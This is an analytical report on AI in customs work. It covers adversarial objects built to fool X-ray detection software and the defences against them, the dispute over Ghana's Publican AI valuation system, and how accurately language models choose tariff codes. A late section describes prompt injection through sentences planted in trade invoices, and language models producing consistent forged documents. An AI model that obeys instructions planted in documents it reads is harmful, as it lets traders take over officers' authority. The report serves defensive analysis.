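A second view may help because an adversarial object that fools a detector from above may not fool it from the side or in a CT scan. Human operators routinely compare top and side views to understand overlapping objects, according to *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025). But the detectors in the X-Adv tests judged one image at a time, so the benefit is unmeasured. In research with cameras, Li and colleagues describe attacks that work from various angles, which also suggests caution. The case for more views is stronger for ordinary concealment, and CASRA reports that overlap and awkward orientation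 cause even fewer problems in CT images, despite their lower resolution.

A different kind of sensor can respond to a property that an adversarial object does not change. Detection dogs, for example, respond to smell. Another possibility is scanning with muons, particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere and that pass through dense cargo that blocks X-rays. *Muon Imaging for Illicit Cargo Detection* (Georgadze, 2025) simulates a one-minute scan that measures how many muons the cargo stops or deflects and compares the result with what the declared goods should produce. If the two differ, the scan continues for another 10 to 30 minutes.

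The simulated scan separated lawful containers from those with hidden drugs almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.7%. This shows that the method could physically work, but the test was much easier than scanning containers at a port. The simulated detectors recorded every muon, and the study used one type of cargo with a fixed density and one large hidden load. Real cargo varies in density, which would cause false alarms, and smaller loads would be harder to detect.

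Weight is simpler to check. A weighbridge reading is independent of the X-ray image, unlike the weight that India's software estimates from the scan. It can reveal a large discrepancy with the declared weight, but not a small package. An extra 20 kg adds only 0.1% to a 20-tonne load, and ordinary differences in packing can easily exceed that.

Comparing the image with the declared contents is more promising for uniform cargo. PCtipp's *KI findet Schmuggelware in Containern* describes research software that learned what tyres and wine bottles look like and flags anything else in the container for a person to check. An adversarial object in such a load would itself be out of place, whereas in a suitcase or mixed consignment it would be one more item among many.

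Lithuanian Customs already combines scans with declarations at its border posts. Its DIRVA system, described in the WTO's *Smarter Screening*, reads each truck or railway wagon's number from the image, finds the matching declaration, searches for anomalies and ranks the vehicles by risk. Analysts make the final decision on inspections, and the results go back into the system.

Analysts have a better chance of catching an adversarial object when the system ranks scans than when it hides every unflagged one, because they can still open a low-ranked image. However, they may not have long to look at it. A Lithuanian train can have about 60 wagons, and analysts have up to 30 minutes to assess it, an average of 30 seconds per wagon. An object that lowers a wagon's score could therefore escape detection because analysts spend their time on other wagons.

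### Reviewing a random share of cleared scans

Rereading a random sample of cleared scans does little against ordinary concealment, but it protects well against adversarial objects because the contraband is still visible in the scan and the software doesn't influence which scans are selected.

If officers review a share r of cleared scans and recognise a visible item with probability v, the chance of catching at least one of n shipments that the software wrongly cleared is

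1 − (1 − r × v)ⁿ

If officers randomly reviewed 5% of shipments and had an 80% chance of recognising the concealed item in each one, they would catch a single smuggled shipment 4% of the time. A smuggler who repeated the method 20 times would have a 56% chance of losing at least one shipment, rising to 87% after 50 shipments. Random review is therefore a weak defence against a single dangerous item, such as a bomb, but useful against regular smuggling. A catch would also give customs an example of the attack for retraining.

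European airport standards already include something similar, called "random alarms". Daniel (2023) and Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security* describe three planned standards for detection software, in which the required share of random alarms falls as the required detection rate rises. This makes sense for ordinary errors, since better software misses less, but it makes less sense for adversarial objects. In the X-Adv tests, DOAM scored lowest on ordinary scans but highest in the best case for the attacker. Customs administrations that adopt alarm-only screening should keep some random review however well the software performs in normal tests.

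### Keeping model details secret

Suppliers in CASRA's survey disclosed little about how their models were built, and many treated their methods of preparing images for analysis as a business secret. Secrecy makes an attack harder to design, but the amount of protection varies by detector. In the digital X-Adv tests, the DOAM detector scored 23% against objects made to fool it and 39% to 55% against objects made to fool other detectors. Faster R-CNN benefited much less, scoring 23% against objects made to fool it and 28% to 30% against the others.

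The tests on real scans already assumed that the attacker did not have access to the exact detector in use. Liu and colleagues designed the objects using one trained copy of DOAM, then tested them on detectors they had trained separately on different images. The scores still fell to between 25% and 33% in the best case for the attacker.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because it prevented the researchers from testing the scanner maker's software. An administration can avoid this by giving an independent laboratory confidential access to the exact version it plans to use. Liu and colleagues took a similar approach after their experiment by sharing their results and defences with two X-ray inspection companies and an airport user.

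### Evidence of use by smugglers

No public report appears to describe a smuggler using an adversarial object against a customs or airport scanner. Such attacks may actually be rare, since they take technical skill, ordinary concealment is simpler, and smugglers gain less from fooling the software where officers still read every image.

But the absence of reports is weak evidence, since a successful attack would be a silent error. Even if officers found the contraband by another method, they might mistake the object that fooled the scanner for ordinary cargo. Agencies also have good reasons not to publish a method that defeated their scanners. Tests with planted items don't make up for the missing reports, because researchers can only imitate what someone has already detected, as Vanessa Pirotta, who led the Australian wildlife study, told Xinhua.

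Customs could check its own seizures for objects that hide contraband from the scanning software. When officers find contraband that is clearly visible in a scan the software cleared, they can scan the cargo again with nearby objects removed one at a time. If the software detects the contraband once a particular object is gone, that object was interfering with detection. The object may be ordinary clutter, but a specialist should examine it before customs disposes of it.

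## Automated valuation of imports and the dispute in Ghana

An X-ray scan can show that a container holds furniture, but not what the importer paid for it. Customs has to judge the price from documents and other prices, and software now does part of that work. When a value is set too high, the importer pays too much and revenue rises, so the error looks like a success in the customs accounts.

### How a valuation model works

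A valuation model gathers prices of comparable goods from sources such as earlier declarations with the same HS code and origin, suppliers' websites and trade data from other countries. It uses these to calculate a range of plausible prices and compares the declared price with that range.

Ghana's system, Publican AI, appears to check declared prices against a range of past sale prices. *Publican Ai flags risks, doesn’t set import values* (Agyeman, 2026) reports that Anthony Sarpong, who heads the Ghana Revenue Authority, explained the system in April 2026 using rice as an example. The system looks up the lowest and highest prices at which the rice has sold, passes a declared price inside that range, and refers a price below it to an officer. Sarpong added that a low price does not prove guilt, since the importer may have found a good deal.

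The system's accuracy depends heavily on where the developer sets the lower limit. If it is the lowest price on record, one false or mistyped declaration can lower it for everyone. If it is the price that a tenth of past sales fell below, about a tenth of honest declarations will fall below it too. Officials have described Publican's limit inconsistently. Sarpong spoke of prices never seen before, but in Graphic Online's *Freight forwarders, importers raise concern over Publican AI* (2026), the finance ministry spoke of values below the global average. By late March the system had flagged 24.7% of declarations, which seems high if it flags only prices never seen before and low if it flags every value below the global average.

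MyJoyOnline's *How Publican AI Sees Your Declaration* (2026), a commentary rather than an official document, describes what happens to a flagged price. An importer who declares less than the bottom of the price range has to supply proof, such as bank transfer records. If the officer is still not satisfied, the customs value appears to rise to a reference value inside the range, rather than only to the bottom of it.

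Suppose that for a container of furniture, A is $8,000, B is $11,000 and C is $14,000, and the duty rate is 20%. An importer buys an end-of-line batch for $7,000 and declares that price, but cannot satisfy the officer.

| Customs value | Duty at 20% |
|---|---|
| $7,000 (price paid) | $1,400 |
| $8,000 (point A) | $1,600 |
| $11,000 (point B) | $2,200 |

The jump to B costs the importer an extra $800, or 57%. A competitor who paid $8,000 for the same furniture owes only $1,600, which is $600 less than the importer who bought it for a lower price. The price check would accept a declared value of $8,000 from an importer who had paid $14,000, and customs would lose $1,200.

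### Honest prices that look false

Discounts are the most obvious source of false alarms. The MyJoyOnline commentary lists clearance sales, bulk purchases, damaged packaging and long relationships with suppliers among the lawful reasons for a low price, and none of these shows up in a product code or a weight.

Used goods are even harder to value because their price depends on their condition. MyJoyOnline's *The Algorithmic Gavel*, a legal commentary, gives the example of a 2025 Mercedes that an importer buys at a genuine American auction for $12,000. A model that estimates price from the make and year would produce a much higher figure.

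A single HS code can also cover goods of very different quality. If most of the past prices under a furniture code are for hardwood tables, honest importers of pine tables will look like fraudsters.

Sudden price changes cause errors in both directions. Suppose that cooking oil sells for $1,000 a tonne and the lower limit is $800. If the market price falls to $700 and the limit stays the same, the model will flag every honest importer. If the price rises to $1,300, an importer can declare a price 38% too low without being flagged.

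Customs can also distort its own price data. If it records a raised value as the price of the goods, that value pushes up the range in the next calculation, which leads to more raised values. The Nigerian records used to test DATE also contained corrected values. A valuation database should therefore keep verified prices separate from customs' own estimates.

### The World Trade Organization rules

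International rules give customs authorities little room to replace a genuine price with an estimate. Article 1 of the WTO's Customs Valuation Agreement (formally the Agreement on Implementation of Article VII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994) makes the transaction value the primary basis for customs value. Ghana adopted these rules in sections 67 and 68 of its Customs Act of 2015.

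Customs may reject the declared price only on certain grounds. Modern Ghana's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) At Ghana’s Ports* lists a relationship between buyer and seller that affected the price, reasonable grounds to believe that the declared value is false, and missing documents. Customs must give its reasons and let the importer justify the price. If it still rejects the price, it has to try these alternatives in order:

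1. The transaction value of identical goods imported at about the same time.
2. The transaction value of similar goods.
3. The deductive value, which is the resale price in the importing country minus costs such as profit, transport and duties.
4. The computed value, which is the cost of production plus profit and expenses.
5. A fallback method that uses other reasonable means.

The Daily Guide version of the article adds that the importer may ask to reverse the order of the deductive and computed methods, and that even the fallback value must not be arbitrary or be based on minimum values.

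A model can support this process by flagging suspicious prices and finding comparable imports. But a web price is often an asking price for a different quantity, and a value picked from a price range is not the price of any particular goods. Customs can use either as a reason to question an importer, but neither is a customs value under the first four alternatives.

The Ghana Revenue Authority took a similar view of its earlier reference prices. Its *Customs Valuation in Ghana* describes these "benchmark values" as a risk management tool for cases where the transaction value does not meet the conditions for acceptance, not as a substitute for the transaction value. In a Kenyan case that did not involve AI, a tribunal held that customs needs a valid reason to depart from the transaction value, according to the law firm Bowmans.

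### Publican AI becomes mandatory

In the Ministry of Finance's *2026 Budget Speech*, Ghana's government asked Parliament to approve an AI system for customs data. Sarpong then told traders that pilot studies had raised revenue by 40 to 45% and that the system would examine every shipment, according to the Ghanaian Times article *AI trade analytics rollout to boost customs revenue by 45%*. A firm based in Cyprus supplies the system.

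Sarpong argued for the system by saying that people had failed to stop the fraud. News Ghana's *AGI and GRA Meet Over Publican AI as Port Dispute Intensifies* (2026) reported a review's finding that Ghana had lost more than 11 billion cedis at its ports in five years. Sarpong blamed collusion among importers, shipping staff and customs officers. Publican would also cut document review time from over two hours to about five minutes.

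The system became mandatory for all imports on March 12, 2026. Some later reports, including Graphic Online's *AI boosts customs revenue by $100m monthly* (2026), date the start to April, the first full month of mandatory use, but reports on the directive and the finance ministry's review give March.

GhanaWeb's *GRA orders mandatory use of Publican AI system for all import clearances* (2026) reports that the directive required officers to base their decisions primarily on the system's outputs. Officers could not complete an assessment below the system's value, but if an officer's own value was equal or higher, the officer's value applied. Local officers could not hear appeals, which went to a central secretariat. Anyone who failed to use the system as the primary tool risked disciplinary action.

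Officers could therefore raise the system's value but not lower it. This pushes values too high even if the system and the officers are both right on average. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low, and the errors are independent. The final value is the higher of the two estimates, so it will be 10% too high three-quarters of the time and 10% too low the rest, which makes it 5% too high on average.

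Paul Kobina Mensah, general secretary of the Ghana Institute of Freight Forwarders, argued that taking the higher value broke section 68(3) of the Customs Act, according to GhanaWeb's *Review Publican AI system at the ports* (2026). Other critics called the system a minimum valuation regime. Their argument is strong if officers followed the directive as GhanaWeb reported it, because local officers could not then accept a value below the system's, even when an importer had a genuine invoice and proof of payment.

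### The April strike and the government's concessions

On March 30, a coalition of traders, forwarders and manufacturers demanded that the government suspend Publican, return to transaction values, disclose the technical documents and commission an independent audit. The finance ministry replied that the system was a "decision making assistance tool". On April 10, Sarpong went further, saying that Publican "does not determine values" and that officers always make the final decision. That is hard to reconcile with the directive, since an officer who cannot go below a number is not free to make the final decision. The MyJoyOnline commentary suggests that the revenue authority was trying to correct the impression its first letter had made.

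Traders' groups went on strike on April 13, citing unpredictable assessments, delays, the lack of a working appeals process and mounting demurrage (the charge for leaving containers at a port too long). Freight forwarders called a three-day strike from April 14. Their demands included a clear method for valuing used goods, according to Graphic Online's *Freight forwarders declare strike over port valuation dispute* (2026).

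The groups suspended the action after meeting with the government on April 16. *Publican AI* (Arthur, 2026) reported their four main demands and the answers they received.

| Demand | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| Suspend Publican immediately | Refused |
| Restore the earlier appeals process, with decisions within 24 hours | Agreed, and doubled the appeals committee to 12 members |
| Disclose fully how the system works | Refused, but offered trade leaders a chance to question the system and its operators |
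| Clarify the terms of a joint committee | Agreed to draft them together on April 20 |

The coalition stressed that it had put the strike on hold and had not withdrawn it.

Some business groups supported the system. The Association of Ghana Industries, which had joined the March protest, backed Publican after a demonstration of the system, according to Graphic Online's *AGI throws weight behind Customs AI valuation system*. The Importers and Exporters Association of Ghana also supported it, but the freight forwarders promptly disputed the association's right to speak for the sector (News Ghana, 2026).

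### From the strike to the end of 2026

Complaints continued after the strike. On April 22, Benjamin Yeboah of the Ghana Union of Traders' Association said on the radio that traders who had paid about GH¢100,000 per container were now paying about GH¢300,000. MyJoyOnline (2026) described this as an increase of up to 300%, but going from GH¢100,000 to GH¢300,000 is an increase of 200%.

Nunoo (2026), in *GRA says Publican AI boosting revenue mobilisation, trade compliance*, reported that a customs official in June called Publican "just one of the tools available to customs officers". Officials also assured importers that they could still appeal. News Ghana's *Ports Pledge Reform Again as AI Duty Anger Persists* reported that freight forwarders were nevertheless demanding a suspension in late June.

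*Publican AI increases assessed customs collections by $300m* (Nunoo, 2026) reports that in August the importers' association that backed Publican said the system had reduced officers' discretion. Previously, identical goods had sometimes attracted different duties depending on which officer handled them. But the association also said that disputes were still slow to resolve and that assessments still fluctuated for similar consignments. It asked for appeals with deadlines and regular reports on the system's performance. Because the association supports Publican, its complaints are harder to dismiss as a defence of the old practices.

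As 2026 ends, Publican is still in use, and the government plans to extend it to vehicles, the largest source of customs revenue. Officials now describe the system as decision support, but nobody appears to have announced that the March rule on minimum values has been withdrawn. Some groups went to court to obtain the government's contract with the supplier, but no judgment seems to have been published. The government has not published how many importers appealed or how many won.

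### What the revenue figures measure

The government has published several estimates of Publican's effect on revenue, and they differ widely. The most detailed is in Ghana's Ministry of Finance's *2026 Mid-year Fiscal Policy Review* (2026). The finance minister's speech on the same day, *2026 Mid-Year Fiscal Policy Review* (Forson, 2026), gives a lower figure for the growth in monthly revenue. *Douanes ghanéennes* (Kpenou, 2026) reports a later estimate in dollars.

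| Source | Comparison | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| News Ghana | Three weeks before and after the introduction (GH¢2.4 billion to GH¢3.6 billion) | 50% |
| Ghana's Ministry of Finance | Monthly revenue in 2025 and 2026 (GH¢4 billion to GH¢5.3–5.5 billion) | 33–38% |
| Kpenou | Monthly revenue before and after April 2026 ($350 million to nearly $450 million) | 29% |
| Forson | Monthly revenue before and after the reforms | about 15% |
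| Ghana's Ministry of Finance | Duties on Publican's values and on importers' declared values, January to July 17 | 17.5% |

The figures in the first row are probably totals for the three weeks. News Ghana reported them as weekly averages, but that cannot be right, because GH¢3.6 billion a week would come to more than GH¢15 billion a month.

The first four rows compare revenue before and after the change, so they also reflect everything else that changed. Ghana's economy grew by 6.4% in the first quarter of 2026, the government had reformed value-added tax and abolished several levies, and the cedi had risen. Even the duties due on importers' own declared values rose by 40% between April and June. Importers may have declared values more honestly because they expected to be caught if they didn't, which would be a benefit of Publican, but they may also have imported more.

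The last row compares two values for the same goods, which avoids most of these problems. The ministry calculated that Publican had added $303 million to assessed collections. But this calculation attributes every increase over the declared value to Publican, although officers also raised values before the system existed. The figure is also based on what customs assessed, and the ministry does not show how much importers paid or won back on appeal.

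Even a perfect measure of extra revenue would not show how much came from stopping fraud and how much from overcharging. In the furniture example, the reference value is $11,000. Suppose one importer paid $11,000 but declared $7,000, while another paid $7,000 and declared it honestly. Customs raises both values to $11,000 and collects an extra $800 from each, so revenue rises by $1,600, half of which is an overcharge.

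The ministry argues that Publican does not raise values indiscriminately, because the total value of imports rose by only 6.3% while assessed collections rose by 17.5%. The difference suggests that the increases fell mostly on goods with high duty rates, or that customs moved some goods to codes with higher rates. Fraud is more profitable on highly taxed goods, so the pattern fits successful detection, but it would also appear if the model overestimated their prices.

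The authority's own estimate of past losses, GH¢11 billion over five years, averages GH¢2.2 billion a year. Publican's $303 million came in less than seven months and is worth about GH¢3.5 billion at the exchange rate implied by the revenue figures. Either the review found only part of the fraud, or some of the $303 million was never owed.

The traders' figure is also hard to interpret. If the flagged 24% of declarations accounted for 24% of the duty, and all of the increase fell on them, the duty on them rose by an average of 73%. A bill that tripled would then be well above average but quite possible. It would be an overcharge if the trader's earlier declarations were true, but if they were false, the trader should already have been paying that much.

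Later official statements have not settled the dispute. In October, the revenue authority was still crediting Publican with an extra GH¢1 billion in April, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026). The ministry's table lists $51.6 million for that month, or roughly GH¢600 million. In late November, allAfrica reported that customs was GH¢14.35 billion short of its revenue goal for the year, more than two and a half months of collections at the mid-year rate. The shortfall does not show that Publican failed, because an ambitious goal could explain it.

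### Evidence from individual shipments

The best evidence for Publican is a handful of cases in the ministry's review. A cement manufacturer declared clinker, the raw material of cement, at 3 US cents per kilogram. Publican flagged the price, and bank records showed that the company had paid 7.5 cents. Another company declared a product at $1,000 to customs but at $16,490.80 on the form it used to send money abroad. These importers were almost certainly cheating, and the proof came from the payment records.

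The ministry's figures for one case are inconsistent. It reports that customs moved IT equipment worth more than $3 million from a 10% to a 20% duty rate and so obtained over GH¢48 million in duty. That is about $4 million, which is more than the declared value of the goods.

The review also lists 20 shipments that Publican valued at 1.9 to 11.2 times the declared amount. Twelve were clinker, mostly valued at about twice the declared amount. Widespread fraud in the cement trade could explain this, but so could a reference price that is too high for bulk clinker. Two resin shipments have identical figures, so one may be a duplicate. A ninefold or elevenfold difference can also come from a mistake in units, such as comparing a price per bag with a price per kilogram. The ministry calls the total difference in the value of the goods, $17.2 million, "revenue at risk", but at a 20% duty rate the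 duty at stake would be about $3.4 million.

### Data that could separate fraud from overcharging

Customs could draw a random sample of the declarations whose values it raised and check each against bank records. Publican flagged about 88,000 declarations by mid-July. If customs had raised the values of most of them, a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of justified increases to within about five percentage points. Some importers would have no clear payment trail, particularly for used goods bought in cash, and customs should report those cases separately instead of counting them as fraud.

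Customs could also measure Publican's effect by hiding its estimated value from officers for a random share of declarations and comparing the final assessments with those for the rest. Checking what importers paid for the goods in both groups would show whether the system makes assessments more accurate or only higher.

Because Publican covered vehicles later than other goods, existing data allow a rougher test. If vehicle revenue grew as fast as other customs revenue after March, most of the growth probably had causes other than Publican. The comparison would have to allow for changes in the number and type of vehicles imported.

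### Controls on a valuation model

Customs should make a valuation model advisory in its written instructions to officers, not only in official statements. A flag from the model should start an inquiry, and the declared price should stand until customs has grounds to reject it. Officers already tend to accept a machine's output (automation bias), and threatening to discipline them for departing from it makes this worse.

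Customs should give the importer a reason for every increase, including the goods it used for comparison, their dates and the valuation method. The importer can then point out, for example, that customs compared its goods with hardwood. For seven of the 20 shipments on its list, the ministry gives no basis other than undervaluation or the risk of it, which only restates the conclusion.

Officers also need the power to set a value below the model's. Sarpong's concern about collusion is a good reason to control that power, since a corrupt officer could accept a false invoice in exchange for a bribe. Customs could require proof of payment for each downward override and have a second officer, chosen at random, approve it. This would be slower than applying a fixed minimum, but honest importers would no longer pay extra duty because of other people's corruption.

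Appeals have to be fast and available at the port. If storage costs $100 a day, after eight days the furniture importer has spent as much on storage as the $800 in dispute, so it makes sense to pay even a wrong bill. Customs can avoid this by releasing the goods against a deposit for the disputed duty. Slow appeals also cancel out the time the system saves. If one declaration in 25 leads to a 48-hour dispute, the average delay is about 115 minutes per declaration, as much as the system saves by cutting the time from two hours to five minutes.

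Finally, customs should publish how many values it raised, how many importers appealed and how many won. A low reversal rate may mean the values were right or appealing was too expensive, so customs needs the random payment checks as well. Separate rates for each type of goods would help locate errors in the model. If importers of used tyres won most of their appeals and clinker importers lost nearly all of theirs, the developers would know to correct the tyre prices first.

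## Language models that classify goods and read trade documents

Customs must identify goods before it can charge the right duty on their price. In Ghana, officers doubled the duty rate on a consignment of IT equipment by moving it to another HS code. Importers, brokers and customs officers can now ask a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to choose the HS code from an invoice or a product description.

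### From a product description to a tariff code

The Harmonized System organizes goods in a tree of six-digit codes. The first two digits give the chapter, the first four the heading and all six the subheading. Countries add their own digits, and the United States uses ten in total. Legal notes include or exclude particular goods, and six General Interpretive Rules settle conflicts. Under one of these rules, a heading that names a product takes precedence over a vaguer one such as "other articles of plastics".

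A chatbot without access to the tariff produces a code from patterns in its training text. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, describe a more careful system, which they developed with co-authors from China Customs. It works in six steps:

1. The model extracts the material, form, function and intended use from the description and sets marketing terms aside.
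2. Two searches of the tariff, one for matching words and one for similar meanings, find about 40 candidate headings.
3. The model compares the product with the text of those headings and keeps about ten.
4. It then receives the legal notes for the remaining headings and narrows them to three. A single exclusion in a note can eliminate a strong candidate.
5. It chooses a six-digit subheading.
6. It outputs three possible codes, each with a confidence score, arguments for and against, and quotations from the notes.

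One test product is a phone screen protector made of self-adhesive plastic film. A model that answers in one step often gives 3926.90, the code for other articles of plastics. The material is right, but heading 3919 specifically covers self-adhesive plastic film, so 3919.90 is the better code.

One digit of a tariff code can depend on a small fact about the product. Wang, Tan and Chen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification*, give the example of a petrol hybrid car. The car falls under 8703.60 if it can charge from a wall outlet and 8703.40 if it can't. Where the two codes have different duty rates, a model that misses this fact gets the duty wrong.

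The code also determines which permits and export controls apply. Zhang and colleagues discuss an anaesthetic cream for tattoos, which someone might classify as a cosmetic (3304.99) or a medicine (3004.90). In a country that requires an import licence for medicines only, cream classified as a cosmetic would bypass the licence check.

### Three robots with three different codes

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a personal assistant robot from Vietnam* (2025) is a published ruling on Ballie, a home robot from Samsung. Ballie is a small sphere on wheels with cameras, a projector, a microphone, a speaker and various sensors. CBP classified it under code 8543.70.9860. Chapter 85 covers electrical equipment, and heading 8543 covers electrical machines that no other heading in the chapter names. The last four digits are specific to the U.S. tariff schedule.

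A model that followed the six steps would find several plausible headings, since Ballie is partly a camera and partly a projector. The word "robot" would not be enough to identify the right one, because CBP has classified robotic products under different headings. In *The tariff classification of an unloading robot system from South Korea* (2025), CBP chose 8428.90.0390, under the heading for lifting and handling machinery. In *The tariff classification of robotic platforms from China* (2025), it chose 8479.89.9599, for machines that Chapter 84 does not name elsewhere.

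CBP noted that Ballie's wheels are its only mechanical feature and that it has no arms, which probably helped keep it out of Chapter 84. An importer who typed only "personal assistant robot" would leave out these details, and a model could easily suggest heading 8479.

The ruling on the Chinese platforms also lists four codes from Chapter 99, which contains temporary and special provisions. Those codes can change while the product's main code stays the same, so a model that copies every code from an old ruling may identify the product correctly and still get the duty wrong.

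### Benchmark scores

The largest public comparison, *HSCODECOMP* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 AI systems on 632 products from online shops, to which 26 experts had assigned ten-digit American codes. The best system, an agent that used GPT-5 to search the tariff and past rulings, got 46.8% of the codes right, compared with 95.0% for human experts. All the systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

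Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025), in *ATLAS*, used 200 descriptions drawn from published American rulings. They also trained an open model on 18,254 other rulings.

| Study | Test products | System | Correct to six digits | Correct to ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuvraj and Devarakonda | 200 from US rulings | GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| Yuvraj and Devarakonda | 200 from US rulings | Model trained on rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |
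| Lan and colleagues | 632 from online shops | GPT-5 alone | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| Lan and colleagues | 632 from online shops | GPT-5 agent | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same 632 | Qwen3.6-plus in six steps | 64.2% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 370 hard cases | DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 17.9% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 370 hard cases | DeepSeek V3.2 with tariff search | 58.3% | Not tested |

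Ten-digit accuracy is low partly because errors accumulate. The GPT-5 agent chose the right chapter, which is the first two digits, for 82% of products. When the digits so far were right, it got the next two right 84% to 89% of the time. After four such steps, fewer than half of the codes were correct.

Qwen3.6-plus, a 2026 model, did only slightly better than the GPT-5 agent on the same products, though it ran without its extended reasoning mode. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody appears to have published comparable scores for them. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes promising answers from Claude Opus 4.8, another 2026 model, on a few export-control questions, but the institute did not measure its accuracy rate.

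The labels in the 632-product benchmark are also in dispute. Zhang and colleagues reviewed all 226 products for which their system's six-digit code differed from the benchmark's, using a second language model and then a human expert. They concluded that the tariff rules supported their system's code in 96 cases and the benchmark's in 34, that professionals could reasonably disagree in 83, and that the data were faulty in 13. Counting the 96 and the 13 as correct would raise the system's accuracy to 81.5%. The paper gives 85.8%, which doesn't match its own counts.

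This audit could only raise the score, because it skipped the products where the system and the benchmark agreed, even though both might have been wrong. By contrast, Lan and colleagues had already asked a new expert to recheck a random tenth of the products, and that expert disagreed with only 2% of the benchmark's codes. The 64.2% is probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much.

A vendor's page, *How We Measured 96.5% 10-digit HTS Accuracy*, reports that in January 2026 the company's product got 193 of the 200 ATLAS cases right. The test cases come from CBP rulings, and the product could search 73,962 such rulings, so it may have looked up some of the answers. The vendor mentions controls against inflated results, but Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *HSCodeComp*, an earlier version of the 632-product study, warned of this problem in tests based on public rulings. A buyer could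 run a fairer test with rulings that CBP issued after the vendor last updated its index.

### Vague descriptions, old tariffs and invented reasons

Traders often leave out the detail that determines a product's code, and a model may guess it. An invoice for a hybrid car, for example, may not show whether the car can be charged from a wall outlet. The system of Zhang and colleagues avoids some guesses by stopping at six digits when the description is not enough to determine the national digits. Long descriptions can also cause errors. Lan and colleagues describe an agent that focused on words such as "aesthetic" and missed the line giving the material as PVC. Wang and colleagues revised or removed ambiguous descriptions from their tests, so real invoices may be harder to classify than even their hard cases.

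Models can also rely on an outdated tariff. According to Thomson Reuters' *From Hours to Minutes*, the codes change on a five-year cycle, while duty rates can change at any time. The 2022 edition of the Harmonized System introduced heading 8524 for flat-panel display modules. A model that learned mostly from earlier records would tend to classify a phone's display as a phone part, as the experts behind the 632-product benchmark did.

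Yang and colleagues sorted wrong answers into outdated codes, codes that do not exist, and valid codes for the wrong product. Agents with search tools made far fewer errors of the first two kinds, so most of their remaining errors were valid codes. Ordinary software can reject a code that is not in the tariff, but a valid code for the wrong product goes unnoticed unless someone compares it with the product.

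A model's explanation for a code can also be wrong. The model may cite a rule that does not exist, or quote a real rule that does not support its answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of commercial legal research tools. Lexis+ AI gave invented or unsupported answers to about 17% of queries and a Westlaw product to about 33%, even though both retrieved real legal documents. A broker should read the cited note in the official tariff, even when the code looks right.

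Customs officers face a similar problem when they query their databases in plain language. Aslett, Cantens and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Compliance Risk Analysis*, an International Monetary Fund technical note, connected several AI agents to a customs database and asked for the largest importer of goods under heading 1511 (palm oil). One agent wrote a query that grouped the records by exporter, and another presented the top result as the largest importer. An officer who saw only that answer would have had no reason to doubt it. The note points out the mistake and adds that human analysts easily make it too.

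### Confidence scores and repeated errors

A model can attach a percentage to its answer, but the percentage is often too high. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 95% confidence for each of 100 codes and 75 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports average gaps of 16 to 27 points for several models on questions unrelated to customs. Adjusting the scores using a set of questions with known answers cut the gap to about 3 points or less. Customs or a broker could do the same with products that experts have already classified, and repeat it whenever the model or the tariff changes.

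Errors also tend to repeat. Lan and colleagues ran the GPT-5 agent up to 16 times per product and took the most common answer, but this barely improved accuracy. Voting should have removed many of the errors if they had been random. Hundreds of importers who sell the same screen protector and use the same tool could therefore all declare the same wrong code.

Customs would have trouble noticing the wrong code because it would look normal beside other declarations. The code could also spread through systems such as South Korea's, which bases its recommendations partly on past declarations.

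Checking one model's codes against a second model's may miss errors that both make. Zhang and colleagues also ran their six steps with a smaller Qwen model, and the two models gave the same six-digit code for 77.4% of products. Since the larger model matched the benchmark for only 64.2%, both models must have given the same code, different from the benchmark's, for at least 13.2% of products. Some of those mismatches may be errors in the benchmark. A model from another company, or a human classifier, would be a more independent check.

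### Instructions inside documents and generated invoices

A language model usually receives its operator's instructions and the submitted document as one sequence of text, and it cannot always tell them apart. A sentence in a trader's invoice can therefore act as an instruction and change the output, even though the trader has no authority over the system. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The possible damage depends on what the model controls. If it only suggests a tariff code, the code may be wrong, but if it can release goods or close a query, the trader may gain some of an officer's power.

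Wording can influence a model even when it contains no instructions. IAPS found that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes relied on hints in the question, such as technical figures that matched the thresholds in a particular export-control category. A trader's description might influence the classification in the same way, whether or not the trader intends it.

Forged paperwork has often contained mistakes, such as totals that don't add up or a weight that differs between the invoice and the packing list. A language model can produce a full set of forged documents that agree with each other, so consistency is weaker evidence that a transaction took place. Software that looks only for contradictions will miss such forgeries.

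Aslett and colleagues expect generative AI to aid new forms of evasion and fraud, but they report no customs case in which this has happened. The benchmark studies report none either, and they do not test for injected instructions. The lack of reported cases is little reassurance, because a successful attempt could look like an ordinary classification error in the records.

### The American limit on unlicensed tools

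In ruling H350722, dated January 16, 2026, CBP considered a foreign online platform that served importers without a customs broker's licence. American law reserves "customs business", which includes preparing documents for filing with CBP, for licensed brokers when someone does it on another party's behalf. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Clarifies Limits for Importer Services Tech Platforms* summarises what CBP decided about the platform's services:

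- The AI classification tool may suggest codes of up to six digits. Eight- or ten-digit suggestions are customs business when the customer has engaged a broker through the platform to make an entry.
- A tool that scans shipping documents and fills in entry data is customs business.
- Submitting the form that registers a new importer is customs business.
- Connecting importers with brokers is allowed, as long as the platform does not help to decide what goes into the entry.

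Commentators disagree about how much a disclaimer helps. Finn (2026), in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI*, sees some room for a more detailed tool if it offers only general guidance, operates separately from brokers' services and carries a meaningful disclaimer. Green Worldwide Shipping (2026), in *CBP Defines Limits of Unlicensed Digital Platforms in Ruling HQ H350722*, holds that a disclaimer does not help once a ten-digit code may be used for an entry. A developer would be unwise to rely on Finn's more lenient reading.

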